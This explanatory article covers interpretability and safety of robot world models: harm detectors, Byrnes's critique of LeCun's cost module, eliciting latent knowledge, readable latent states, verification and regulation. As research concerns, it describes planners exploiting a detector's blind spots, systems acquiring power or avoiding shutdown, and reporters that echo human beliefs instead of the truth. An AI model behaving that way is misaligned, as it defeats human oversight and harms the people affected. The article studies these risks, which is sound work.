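People can read the rule, but its input is a latent state, which in V-JEPA 2 is about 360,000 numbers. The system has to convert those numbers into a degree of harm. Nobody knows in advance which numbers matter, so a developer would most likely train a small network, a harm detector, on labeled examples of harmful and harmless scenes. Even if the developer then freezes the detector and calls it hard-wired, it is still a learned probe, but unlike an ordinary probe, its output determines what the robot may do.

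A harm detector can't recover what the encoder has thrown away. If two scenes x₁ and x₂ produce the same latent state, then

E(x₁) = E(x₂), so C(E(x₁)) = C(E(x₂))

for every possible cost function. The risk is greatest in models trained mainly to predict reward, which may leave out the glass beside the cup. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, warn that a state may be sufficient for the task and yet omit facts that matter for safety.

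A JEPA discards information for a different reason. LeCun tells Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that the representation will leave out details nobody can predict, which makes the remaining predictions reliable. That is sensible for the flicker of leaves outside the window, but a toddler's next step is also hard to predict, and the robot needs to allow for it. LeCun says in his 2022 paper that a world model should represent several possible futures at once, which would cover the toddler if training made the model represent her possible steps.

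Suppose the information is there and the harm detector is good. The planner then searches for plans with a low cost, and some plans have a low cost because the detector is wrong about them. Say it wrongly clears one harmful plan in 1,000. If 800 of the candidates are harmful and the errors are independent, the chance that it clears at least one is

1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

If the harmful plans are also quicker, the planner will choose the one the detector missed. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC's makes this worse, because it samples each new round of candidates around the best-scoring plans from the previous round. Testing the detector on a thousand random scenes would make it look far more reliable than it is on the plans the planner chooses.

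Over longer tasks the critic matters more than the fixed rules do. Suppose that clearing a table takes a minute, the rollout covers three seconds, and a child is standing beside the table. To keep the sums short, count the critic only once, at the end of the rollout:

| Plan | Intrinsic cost during rollout | Critic's estimate of later cost | Total | True later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the child to leave | 3 | 20 | 23 | 20 |
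| Reach past the child | 5 | 12 | 17 | 40 |

The intrinsic cost correctly favours waiting, but the planner chooses to reach past the child because the critic underestimates the future cost. Perhaps the critic's memory holds few episodes with children in them. An overseer who had checked every line of the fixed rules would not have found this error.

Also, if the encoder keeps learning after the developer has frozen the detector, the detector may start to measure something else, as the speed limit did in rotated coordinates.

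### Byrnes's critique and the replies to it

The fullest criticism of the intrinsic cost is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He accepts that such a system might be made safe, but argues that nobody knows what code in the intrinsic cost module would make it safe.

Part of Byrnes's objection concerns the drives LeCun lists for a robot, which include hunger, pain and curiosity. A capable system that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it, and one that dislikes pain has a reason to make sure nobody can cause it. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the way very different goals give a system reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Byrnes thinks deleting the three drives wouldn't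 be enough, because curiosity may be necessary for learning and a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, creates the same incentives.

LeCun had already rejected fears of this sort in a 2019 essay for Scientific American, where he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring with it a drive to dominate. The essay answers the idea that intelligent machines will want power for its own sake, but not Byrnes's argument, which assumes only that power would be useful for some other goal the machine has.

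The other part concerns the drives that are supposed to make the system kind. LeCun describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes proposes a plausible version. People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the ratings, and the developer freezes the trained network inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they thank it all day. The network might score that scene very highly. He argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect the robot not to do this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would.

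The failure can occur in both the frozen network, which has to judge scenes unlike any that people rated, and the critic, which has to judge plans unlike any the system has carried out. The planner's search tends to find the mistakes that either one makes. Byrnes considers penalising unfamiliar plans, which would keep the system closer to cases people have checked. But he says the obvious versions of this penalty would also stop the system from learning or inventing anything new.

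One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design takes latent states as input rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that using latent states might help the network generalise, but thought it could make labelling much harder. If a person feels physically well but is distressed, the latent state may mostly reflect one fact or the other, and the labeller cannot see which. He also asked how a fixed cost module could keep working while the latent variables changed. One proposed answer was to update the world model only between versions, slowly enough for the cost module and the people supervising it to keep up. That seems workable, though it would lose much of the benefit of a robot learning on the job.

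Byrnes also sees an advantage in the architecture. Even if the world model and the critic are both unreadable, engineers know where each one is stored and what it is for, so they can intervene in ways that a single undivided network doesn't allow. Another commenter doubted that the components' labels would stay accurate, since the actor and critic may each learn their own partial world model and do some planning.

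*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's architecture in response. It says the problem of plans that exploit the critic's blind spots is "unsolved even in humans", since ambitious people make such plans too. It suggests relying on tested scientific theories rather than intuitive guesses, and keeping people and AI systems in agreement on those theories. It describes these as responses, not solutions. In October 2026, LeCun still publicly held that better architecture and engineering would deal with the risks.

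### Overheated wax and spilled rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested safety limits in latent space on a real robot arm. They chose two tasks in which an ordinary colour camera misses something the limit depends on.

In the first, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep it below about 72°C. The team trained one Dreamer model on colour video and another on colour and infrared video together, from 180 recordings in which a person steered the arm up or down. A safety detector then learned to score latent states, with negative scores for overheated wax. A filter used those scores to rate each action:

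Q(z, a) = min{ r, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

Here r is the detector's score for the current state z, and z′ is the predicted next state. Q is the lowest score the robot will reach if it takes action a now and the safest actions afterwards. If the current score is 0.8 and the score drops as low as 0.4 even with the safest later actions, Q is 0.4. When Q fell below a threshold, the filter overrode the robot's normal instruction to leave the pan where it was.

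The robot lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with infrared, but left it on the hotplate in 85% of trials with colour alone. The colour-only filter intervened, often early, but the action it chose as safest usually wasn't lifting the pan. In one rollout, the colour-only model predicted that the wax would overheat even as the arm raised the pan off the heat.

The second task was to avoid spilling rice from an opaque bottle that might be full or empty. A colour camera shows spilled rice but not whether there is any in the bottle, which a touch sensor on the gripper can detect. The team tilted a full bottle 50 times. The colour-only model had predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. The model with touch made that mistake once.

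Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the colour image doesn't reveal whether the limit is already broken. The rice problem is a prediction gap: the camera reveals a spill, but too late. To detect the first kind, they measure how much a sensor reading X tells about the safety label Y:

share of uncertainty removed = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about whether the situation is safe, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the reading is known. The score is 1 if the reading removes all the uncertainty and 0 if it removes none. The team estimated a lower limit for the score by fitting a linear probe to the encoder's output.

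| | Share of uncertainty removed | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.22 | 87% |
| Wax, infrared | 0.80 | 97% |
| Rice, colour | 0.96 | 99% |
| Rice, touch | 0.22 | 84% |

An accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it sounds, because the wax was at a safe temperature most of the time and a probe that always answered "safe" would also have scored well. The information measure shows the gap much more clearly. It can't detect the rice problem, because colour video does show a spill once it has happened. To test for that problem, the team ran each model forward 16 steps without new observations and compared the predicted safety labels with the real ones. Both rice models did very well overall, but where they disagreed, the one with touch was right about three-quarters of the time.

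The team then tried to make colour-only robots safer. For the wax, they trained a model that received colour video but also had to predict infrared, the same idea that made stiffness readable in Tan and colleagues' experiments. The robot now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although it had not learned to recognise overheating. The information score for its encoder was still only 0.15, and it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

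For the rice task, the researchers left the model unchanged and made the robot more cautious. They took the spill probabilities each model had predicted before the 50 real spills and set that model's threshold so that only about 12% of them fell below it. The robot could pour only if the predicted chance of a spill was under the threshold. This method, called conformal calibration, keeps the rate of missed spills near 12% as long as future cases resemble the calibration cases. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model.

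After calibration, both robots poured from a full bottle in 14% of trials, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch poured in 60% of trials and the colour-only robot in 18%. Calibration had made the colour-only robot safer by stopping it from pouring in most trials, whether the bottle was full or empty.

These results are encouraging for a developer who knows which quantity is missing. The researchers knew because they had hidden it themselves, and the infrared camera supplied the wax labels. They call the more general danger "unknown unknowns", facts that neither the sensors nor the latent state contain and that nobody has thought to measure.

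### A diamond behind a camera

In the wax experiment, a better sensor could show when the colour camera was misleading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, considers the case where people have no better sensor but the model has inferred the truth. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, published it as a technical report.

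It describes a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's doors and machinery, and a camera points at the diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, is a world model that predicts what the camera will record after a given sequence of actions. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to the owner. That video may be the same whether the actions keep thieves out or let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the lens.

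To predict the video accurately, the predictor may have to represent the theft and the photograph in its latent state. So that the owner can ask about them directly, the developers add a reporter, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on scenes that people have examined and labelled.

Two very different reporters can do well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the latent state that represents the diamond and reports what that part encodes. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that instead.

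| What happened | What the camera shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody broke in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief took the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| Thief took it and left a photograph | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training scenes all resemble the first two rows, both reporters get every answer right, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Adding scenes like the third row makes the problem worse if people label them from the video, because the translator is then penalised for not matching the wrong labels. In a set of 10,000 labels with 100 such mistakes, a perfect translator would fail to match 100 labels and a perfect simulator would match them all, so training would push towards the simulator.

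A harm detector is a reporter trained to predict one thing, whether a state is harmful. If people had labelled the wax from the colour video, a detector trained on their labels would have learned to recognise wax that looks overheated, even if the latent state contained the wax's temperature. LeCun's planner could then satisfy the rule while the wax overheated, as long as it looked normal.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several remedies and look for a case in which each would fail. One is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating is simpler than simulating a person. That might work if the predictor's concepts resemble human ones. If it represents the vault very differently from the way people do, translating could take a much larger network than simulating the owner. Another remedy is to have better-informed people, helped by other AI systems, label the scenes. The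 reporter may then learn to simulate a better-informed person, who can still miss a sufficiently clever theft.

### Attempts to get a truthful reporter

The Alignment Research Center ran a prize competition in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but no proposal solved the problem in the worst case, which was the standard the center had set. Most experiments since then have used language models and a less demanding standard.

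Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without human labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They took a statement and its negation, and trained a probe to give each a probability p of being true by minimising

loss = [p(statement) − (1 − p(negation))]² + min{p(statement), p(negation)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from answering 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Across six models, the probe was about four percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers. Because no person labels the examples, the training doesn't directly reward a human simulator.

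But Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary yes-or-no features, not just truth, can satisfy the same loss. When they added irrelevant words to the questions, the probe could learn to detect which word was present. When the text included a character's opinion, the probe could learn to detect that opinion, a failure close to the human simulator.

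*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), by Alex Mallen and colleagues, reports a more hopeful result. They trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes to look for the right answers in the models' internal states. The best probe recovered 89% of the performance lost to the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than the ones used to train it. This is a much easier case than the vault, because the researchers knew the right answers and had trained the models to give false ones. Still, it shows that a probe trained where labels are reliable can sometimes find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

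Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research built a closer analogue of the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023). Their text datasets include cases where every measurement indicates success but the outcome was a failure. A detector has to tell these cases from real successes, and it gets trustworthy labels only for easier examples. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell well short of perfect detection.

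Little of this transfers directly to a robot's world model, because a video clip or a latent state has no standard opposite in the way that a statement has a negation. The reconstruction score used to train natural language autoencoders also avoids human judgments of truth, but it failed to exclude many false claims.

Adding another instrument is a partial remedy that is available in the physical world but often not for text. A scale under the diamond would reveal the photograph trick. Developers could stage such thefts and label them using the scale, which would give them training scenes where the translator is right and a simulator of someone watching the video is wrong. But the reporter might instead learn to predict what a person would believe from the camera and the scale together, in which case it would miss a theft where the thief left a stone of the same weight.

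## Ways to build world models that people can read or bound

A probe or a reporter must work with whatever latent state training has produced. Developers can instead change the training so that parts of the state have meanings people chose, or build a separate model that people can read from the start. They can also leave the model opaque and limit what the robot can physically do.

### Latent states with names

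The most thorough version replaces the latent state with a list of named facts. Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues did this for small grid worlds in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026). In one of these worlds, an agent has to press a button to open a door, then reach a goal without stepping on lava. For every cell of the grid, the encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as "the agent is here" or "there is lava here". The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand as logical rules. For example, if the agent moves right and the next cell has no wall or closed door, the agent ends up in that cell.

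Nobody labels the cells. For each training episode in this world, the encoder gets three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The rules connect these labels to individual frames. If vₜ is the degree to which the agent is on the goal at step t, the degree to which it ever gets there is

v(ever on goal) = 1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁) … (1 − v_T)

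Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 at three steps give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.93. If the label is that the agent reached the goal, training raises this number, and the other rules help determine where and when the agent reached it.

The team compared this model with a version of LeWorldModel adapted to the grid, whose latent state they read with a linear probe. They scored both models with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every object and reports none that isn't there. Both were almost perfect on single frames. After 40 predicted steps, the score for the agent and the door, which are the things that change, was still 1.00 for the named model, against 0.86 for LeWorldModel. With 50 training episodes instead of 3,200, the scores were 0.98 and 0.57.

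The team then made the door open and close repeatedly. They replaced the rules for movement and the door without retraining the encoder, and the named model solved 94.9% of the tasks. LeWorldModel solved 7.2%, but it couldn't be given the new rules, so much of the gap comes from the named model having been given correct ones. Still, an engineer can correct the named model by editing a line of logic, which isn't possible with a learned dynamics model such as LeWorldModel's.

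This method requires a complete set of rules for a world that is fully visible and contains no chance, and nobody has such rules for a kitchen. Even on the grid, naming a concept didn't guarantee that the encoder would learn the intended meaning. One rule states that if the agent tries to move but stays where it is, a wall or the door must be ahead. An encoder can satisfy this rule by finding the wall, or by outputting that there is no agent anywhere. When the team removed the safeguard against the second solution, the F1 score over all concepts fell from 1.00 to 0.25.

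Physical-state grounding asks for less. It keeps a learned latent state and ties part of it to measurements. Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Forward Prediction Enough?*, added two small networks to LeWorldModel's training. One has to recover the robot's own state, such as its joint angles and the position and direction of its gripper, from each latent state. The other has to recover how far the joints moved between two latent states:

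loss = LeWorldModel's loss + 0.1 · (error in robot state + error in joint changes)

Without the extra terms, probes could barely recover the direction the gripper faced, with a correlation of at most 0.11. With them, a linear probe reached 0.94 and a small neural network reached 0.98. Robots record these measurements anyway, so collecting the labels takes almost no extra work. Performance also improved. On a real two-armed robot, average success over three tasks rose from 60.0% to 79.3%, though in that test the encoder's output went to a learned policy rather than a planner.

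The method covers only the robot's own body, because no log records the weight of a cup or the position of a child. Yan and colleagues discard the two networks after training because the robot doesn't need them, but an overseer would have good reason to keep them as measuring tools.

Object slots divide the latent state by object. In *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026), the encoder fills two or four slots, each a list of 128 numbers, which compete for regions of the picture. Across four simulated tasks, planning with slots succeeded in an average of 92.9% of trials, compared with 79.8% for LeWorldModel. In the block-pushing task, one slot followed the pusher and another the block. But a linear probe could also recover the block's position from the pusher's slot (correlation 0.873) and the background slot (0.884), so deleting the block's slot would not remove this information from the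 model.

Good planning isn't evidence that a model's slots match objects. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) compared an encoder that gave each object its own slot with one that split objects across slots and mixed them with the background. The model with the second encoder succeeded in 85.3% of trials when it also received the robot's own position and an extra training task, compared with 84.7% for the model with the first encoder and neither aid. Every model tested failed when an object's shape changed.

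*SCOUT* (2026), a system that plans around hidden objects, has slots a person can read without a probe. Each contains seven numbers: three for the object's centre, three for its size, and one for the probability that it exists. An operator could see that the model assigns an 80% probability to there being an object behind a cereal box. That would help in a case Wang and colleagues imagine, in which a robot's internal state drops an obstacle that is out of sight, the model predicts a clear path, and the robot can't stop in time. The slots don't record an object's weight, its temperature, or whether a bottle is full.

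### What a named value can hide

A concept bottleneck is a model whose last part receives only a set of named concepts, so in theory people can trace every output to those concepts. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) explain why this often fails. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode whether the cancer has spread in the exact value it gives for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

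Parisini and colleagues detect leakage with mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose two concepts are fair coin flips, and the answer is yes if either coin lands heads. The answer has 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the first coin removes 0.31 bits. If knowing the model's value for the first coin removes 0.6 bits, that value must contain information beyond how that coin landed.

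Developers can block this kind of leakage by training the two parts separately and rounding every concept to 0 or 1, but the model then loses any accuracy that came from the hidden information. An incomplete list of concepts is one of the main causes of leakage, and a robot's list will always be incomplete, so developers who train for performance will be under constant pressure to tolerate some leakage.

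A model may also represent a named quantity but barely use it. Tan and colleagues gave one of their models extra training targets that depended directly on an object's mass, drag and stiffness. This raised a probe's R² for mass from 0.10 to 0.48. But the predicted difference between pushing and not pushing depended on mass only 23% as strongly as it does in the true physics, and the error was no lower than before. This was largely because of how they had trained the prediction step. A new prediction network trained directly on the effect of a push had an error of 0.19, compared with 0.34 for one trained on future latent states. A developer who wants a quantity to be both readable and used therefore has to train and test for each separately.

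### Descriptions in words

An overseer may want to ask about things that no list of concepts covers. Developers can allow this by attaching a language model to the world model. They train a connecting network on pairs of latent states and sentences, so that it converts the states into inputs the language model accepts, much as Meta's team did for V-JEPA 2. The main difficulty is getting the sentences. People can easily write them about cups and doors, but sentences about grip force would need data from sensors or a simulator.

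*Semantic World Models* (2025), by Jacob Berg and colleagues, describes a world model that makes its predictions in words. It adapts a model that already handles images and text to answer questions about the future, such as whether the gripper will touch a block after a given series of actions. A planner then uses the answers to choose actions. People can read exactly what the planner uses, but not how the network arrived at it, and the planner has no information about anything the questions don't cover.

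It is hard to show that a separate describer's sentences reflect the latent state. A describer can score well by always giving the most common answer, so high accuracy isn't enough, as with the wax probe. A describer trained on people's captions may also become a human simulator, like the reporter in the vault example. The reconstruction score used for natural language autoencoders doesn't settle the question either.

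A better test is to edit the latent state and watch both the description and the rollout.

| After an edit to the latent state | The rollout changes | The rollout stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The description changes to match | The describer tracks something the model uses | The describer reports something the model ignores |
| The description stays the same | The describer misses something the model uses | The edit probably touched nothing relevant |

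Tan and colleagues report a case where such a check would matter. A probe could read the drag on a gliding object almost perfectly from one of their models, yet the model predicted that objects would glide further as drag increased. A describer attached to this model might output "high drag, so it will stop soon". That would be true of the object and faithful to the latent state, but wrong about what the model predicts, which determines the robot's plan. The overseer would have to compare the sentence with the rollout.

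### A world model that people can check

Some alignment researchers have argued since 2023 that engineers could make a system safe if they could read its world model, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. People care about things like a patient's health, which no sensor measures directly. If engineers could find the patient's health in the world model, they could use it to write the cost function that LeCun's design leaves open. These researchers expect the world model to be readable because many parts of an AI system have to use it, so it should store its contents in a consistent format. Anyone who worked out that format could then read the whole model.

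Evidence from language models counts against a single consistent store of knowledge. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) describes a way to edit individual facts in a model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't bring it up when asked about Rome. Defenders of the single-store view can reply that more capable systems will need better-connected knowledge. Another objection is that a model may contain several overlapping versions of a concept such as health and leave out others, depending on how it was trained, so reading the model only after training might be too late.

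Later work therefore proposes building a standalone world model that is separate from any system that acts and is designed to be readable. People could consult it, or train a robot whose only information about the world comes from it. Critics point out that an accurate world model has to include people and perhaps other AI systems, and that a detailed enough simulation of a scheming agent might itself become dangerous. Supporters suggest restricting the model to physics or biology, although its training measurements would still reflect people's choices about what to record. In 2025, this was a research agenda without a working system. The grid worlds are a very small example of what it would produce.

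*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a programme for building systems with three parts: a world model, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that a proposed action or program meets the specification in the world model, or that the chance of failure is below some limit. The paper also ranks world models by how far people can trust them, with trained black boxes near the bottom and models that experts have fully audited much higher.

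The skidding car from the earlier example shows what such a proof provides. Suppose that experts agree the friction of the roads in question lies between 0.3 and 0.8. At 20 metres per second, the longest braking distance is

20² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.8) ≈ 68 metres

A verifier could then certify any driving program that always starts braking at least 68 metres before an obstacle. The certificate covers every value in the range, including values the car has never encountered, which no number of test drives could do. But the model doesn't include ice. On ice with a friction of 0.1, the car needs 204 metres to stop, so a certified program could still hit the obstacle, even though the proof is valid for the model.

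In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the threats people worry about most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model completely enough to support strong guarantees. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the modelling, which answers the objection that modelling takes too much effort better than the objection that the models would be incomplete. The approach looks most promising for engineered systems such as power grids, where people wrote most of the rules. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed it in 2024 with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed.

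Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI keeps many world models instead of one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system that has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and the other answers questions by averaging over them:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | theory, action)

Suppose one theory has a 95% probability and gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while another has a 5% probability and gives it a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 2.1%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action, even though the risk under the more likely theory is below that limit. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as this kind of guardrail for other AI agents.

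The sum can account for a danger, such as ice, only if at least one theory includes it. There are also far too many theories to list, so a neural network has to approximate the sum, and people would have to trust that network without being able to read it. The 2025 paper proposes the system but does not demonstrate it. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit with about $30 million in initial funding, in June 2025 to build it.

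### Limits outside the model

A developer can also treat the world model as a black box and bound the robot from outside. For example, a robot arm can have two safety circuits that don't use the world model. One cuts the motors and applies the brakes when a force sensor in the wrist measures more than 30 newtons, and the other caps the arm's speed.

The arm doesn't stop at once. It travels a little further while the circuit reacts, then further still while it brakes, and the force on whatever it is pressing keeps rising. A cautious estimate of the highest force is

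F_max = F₀ + k · (v·t + v²/2a)

Here F₀ is the 30-newton threshold, k is the stiffness of what the arm is pressing, v is the arm's speed, t is the reaction time, and a is the braking deceleration. Suppose the arm presses a soft part of the body with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, reacts in 10 milliseconds, and brakes at 10 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, it travels another 60 millimetres before stopping, and the force could reach 630 newtons. At 0.28 metres per second, it travels less than 7 millimetres, and the force stays just under 100 newtons.

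An engineer can measure the speed, the delay and the braking on a test bench. If those measurements hold and the stiffness is right, the limit holds whatever the 360,000 numbers in the latent state represent. Industrial robots that work beside people already limit speed and force this way. With the limit in place, the arm takes over two seconds instead of 0.6 to reach 60 centimetres, and it can't open a drawer that needs a 40-newton pull.

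The guarantee depends on the stiffness. A hand trapped against a worktop might have a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the same arm moving at the same low speed could then press on it with about 530 newtons. Many other harms occur below the threshold.

| Event | Force at the wrist | Does the cut-off act? |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper pushes into someone's stomach | Rises past 30 newtons | Yes |
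| The arm's elbow hits someone | Possibly almost none | Perhaps not |
| A knife in the gripper touches a hand | 20 newtons | No |
| The arm pours boiling water over a hand | The weight of a kettle | No |
| The arm puts a cloth on a lit hob | Normal | No |
| The arm hands over the wrong medicine | Normal | No |

A force of twenty newtons is harmless when spread over a square centimetre of skin, but on a knife tip of a tenth of a square millimetre it produces a thousand times the pressure. Developers can add sensors at the other joints, forbid the arm to hold knives, and put a heat detector above the hob, but each measure deals only with a harm that somebody thought of. Mistakes with medicine are harder to catch, because no simple sensor can tell that a pill is wrong for a particular person. That requires a system that represents who the patient is and what the pill does, so developers again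 have to work out how to read a model.

Stopping can also do harm. If the cut-off had frozen the arm in Kim and colleagues' experiment while it held the pan of wax over the hotplate, the wax would have overheated. Designers have to choose a safe way to stop for each task, but a simple circuit has no information about which task the robot is doing.

An outside limit also must not share the model's causes of failure. Wang and colleagues warn that parts which share representations and data can fail together. Suppose the planner and a separate stopping system each miss an obstacle once in 100 approaches. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 approaches. If half of each system's misses come from an encoder they share, both miss it about once in 200. A camera-based stop that reads the planner's latent state has this weakness. A force sensor doesn't, but it can react only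 after the arm has touched something.

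## What laws, standards and outside evaluators can check

An inspector can check a robot arm's force limit by pressing a gauge against the gripper. People who evaluate advanced AI mostly type prompts and read the answers, along with any reasoning the model writes out. Tran points out that model cards, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and the tests that government AI institutes run were all developed around systems with readable outputs. V-JEPA 2-AC gives an evaluator nothing to read, so to find out what it would do if a child reached for the cup, someone has to stage the scene with a dummy hand and a real robot arm.

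Government testing in the United States also leans towards language models. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the country's main AI evaluation centre, which is part of NIST, measures ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and looks for dangerous skills in hacking, chemistry and biology. The centre's draft advice on benchmarks, released for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, is for language models. A newer programme uses test data that developers have not seen, but PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that it will start with vision-language models, which can also answer in words.

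NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (draft, August 2026) offers a four-stage method for designing a custom test of almost any AI system. A robot maker could use it to test a world model, but would still have to decide which predictions matter and how much error to accept.

### Whether the learned environment is valid

Rules for language models mostly concern content, and rules for AI agents concern which actions a system may take and who supervises it. In their July 2026 brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators also need to cover the validity of world models. Because engineers can use a world model in place of reality to train or test another system, Zhang and colleagues think someone has to establish that the learned environment is valid for that purpose. If it isn't, the error carries over to every system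 trained in it and every certificate based on it.

Zhang and colleagues find none of the main benchmarks adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. The benchmarks they review include VBench, which scores visual quality and smoothness; VideoPhy, which tests everyday physics in generated video; and LIBERO, which counts how often simulated robots finish a task. Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), co-written by Fei-Fei Li, reports that leading models now score almost perfectly on simulated tasks but that their real-world reliability remains limited.

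The proposed safeguards get stricter the closer a system comes to physical action. NIST would develop shared tests, and each sector's agency would define the operating conditions and the incidents that companies must report. Until those tests exist, regulators would keep requiring field trials. An evaluator independent of the developer would run the tests and choose the conditions, because a developer who could choose conditions such as the weather could pass almost any outside test.

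The other two safeguards concern data. Developers would delete raw recordings of homes and streets once they no longer need them to validate a simulator. Deployed systems would keep a time-stamped record of what they perceived, the state they inferred and the action they took. These aims can conflict, because an accident investigator may want footage that the privacy rule required the company to delete.

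For V-JEPA 2-AC, "the state it inferred" would be 360,000 unlabelled numbers. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment*, which turns the brief into a checklist for contracts and audits, also recommends that the record identify the versions of the model and simulator, the decisions of any safety layer, and human interventions. An investigator who has the right version of the encoder can fit a probe after the accident and apply it to the recorded numbers, which are close to useless otherwise.

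The brief discloses that HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, and that Li runs World Labs. The brief calls for public datasets and opposes a "rigid regulatory playbook", positions that would suit a company like World Labs. It also demands independent testing, which such a company would presumably welcome less.

### When the seller owns the simulator

Suppose a city wants to buy a self-driving shuttle, and the vendor claims that it fails to stop for a pedestrian in heavy rain at most once in 10,000 encounters. To support that claim with 95% confidence, the city would need n trials without a failure, where

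(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000

At 20 trials a day on a wet track, that takes about four years. A simulator could be much faster, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the most useful one is often the vendor's own, because it depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors, design and known failures. The city may then be unable to tell whether the shuttle is robust or does well only in conditions the vendor selected.

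The city could use its track days to test the simulator instead of the shuttle. In the earlier skidding example, a car needed 51 metres to stop on a wet road and the model predicted 29. A few measured stops would reveal an error of that size. The city would need permission to run the same stops in the vendor's simulator, and then to run 30,000 rainy encounters that it chose itself. These tests would still miss simulator errors in conditions the track can't reproduce, such as a crowd leaving a stadium.

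Amy Zegart, another co-author, wants every government purchase of such systems to require independent tests, access to the simulated environment and real-world validation. Military buyers already ask for much of this. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires programme managers to give testers access to training data, trained models and technical specifications. A city has much less bargaining power than the Pentagon, so it would probably need a law or a joint purchase with other cities to get the same terms.

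### What the existing rules reach

Tran sets out four questions for policymakers. Which rules already apply to world models, and who may certify systems that use them? Has AI policy kept up as the frontier moves beyond language models? How should regulators treat failures that may appear only after deployment? Are world models a priority for strategic competitors? On whether policy has kept up, she expects regulators to deal with many more companies, because makers of jet engines and chemical plants hold sensor data that AI labs can't replicate. She considers world models a priority for China, which named them in a 2025 research roadmap.

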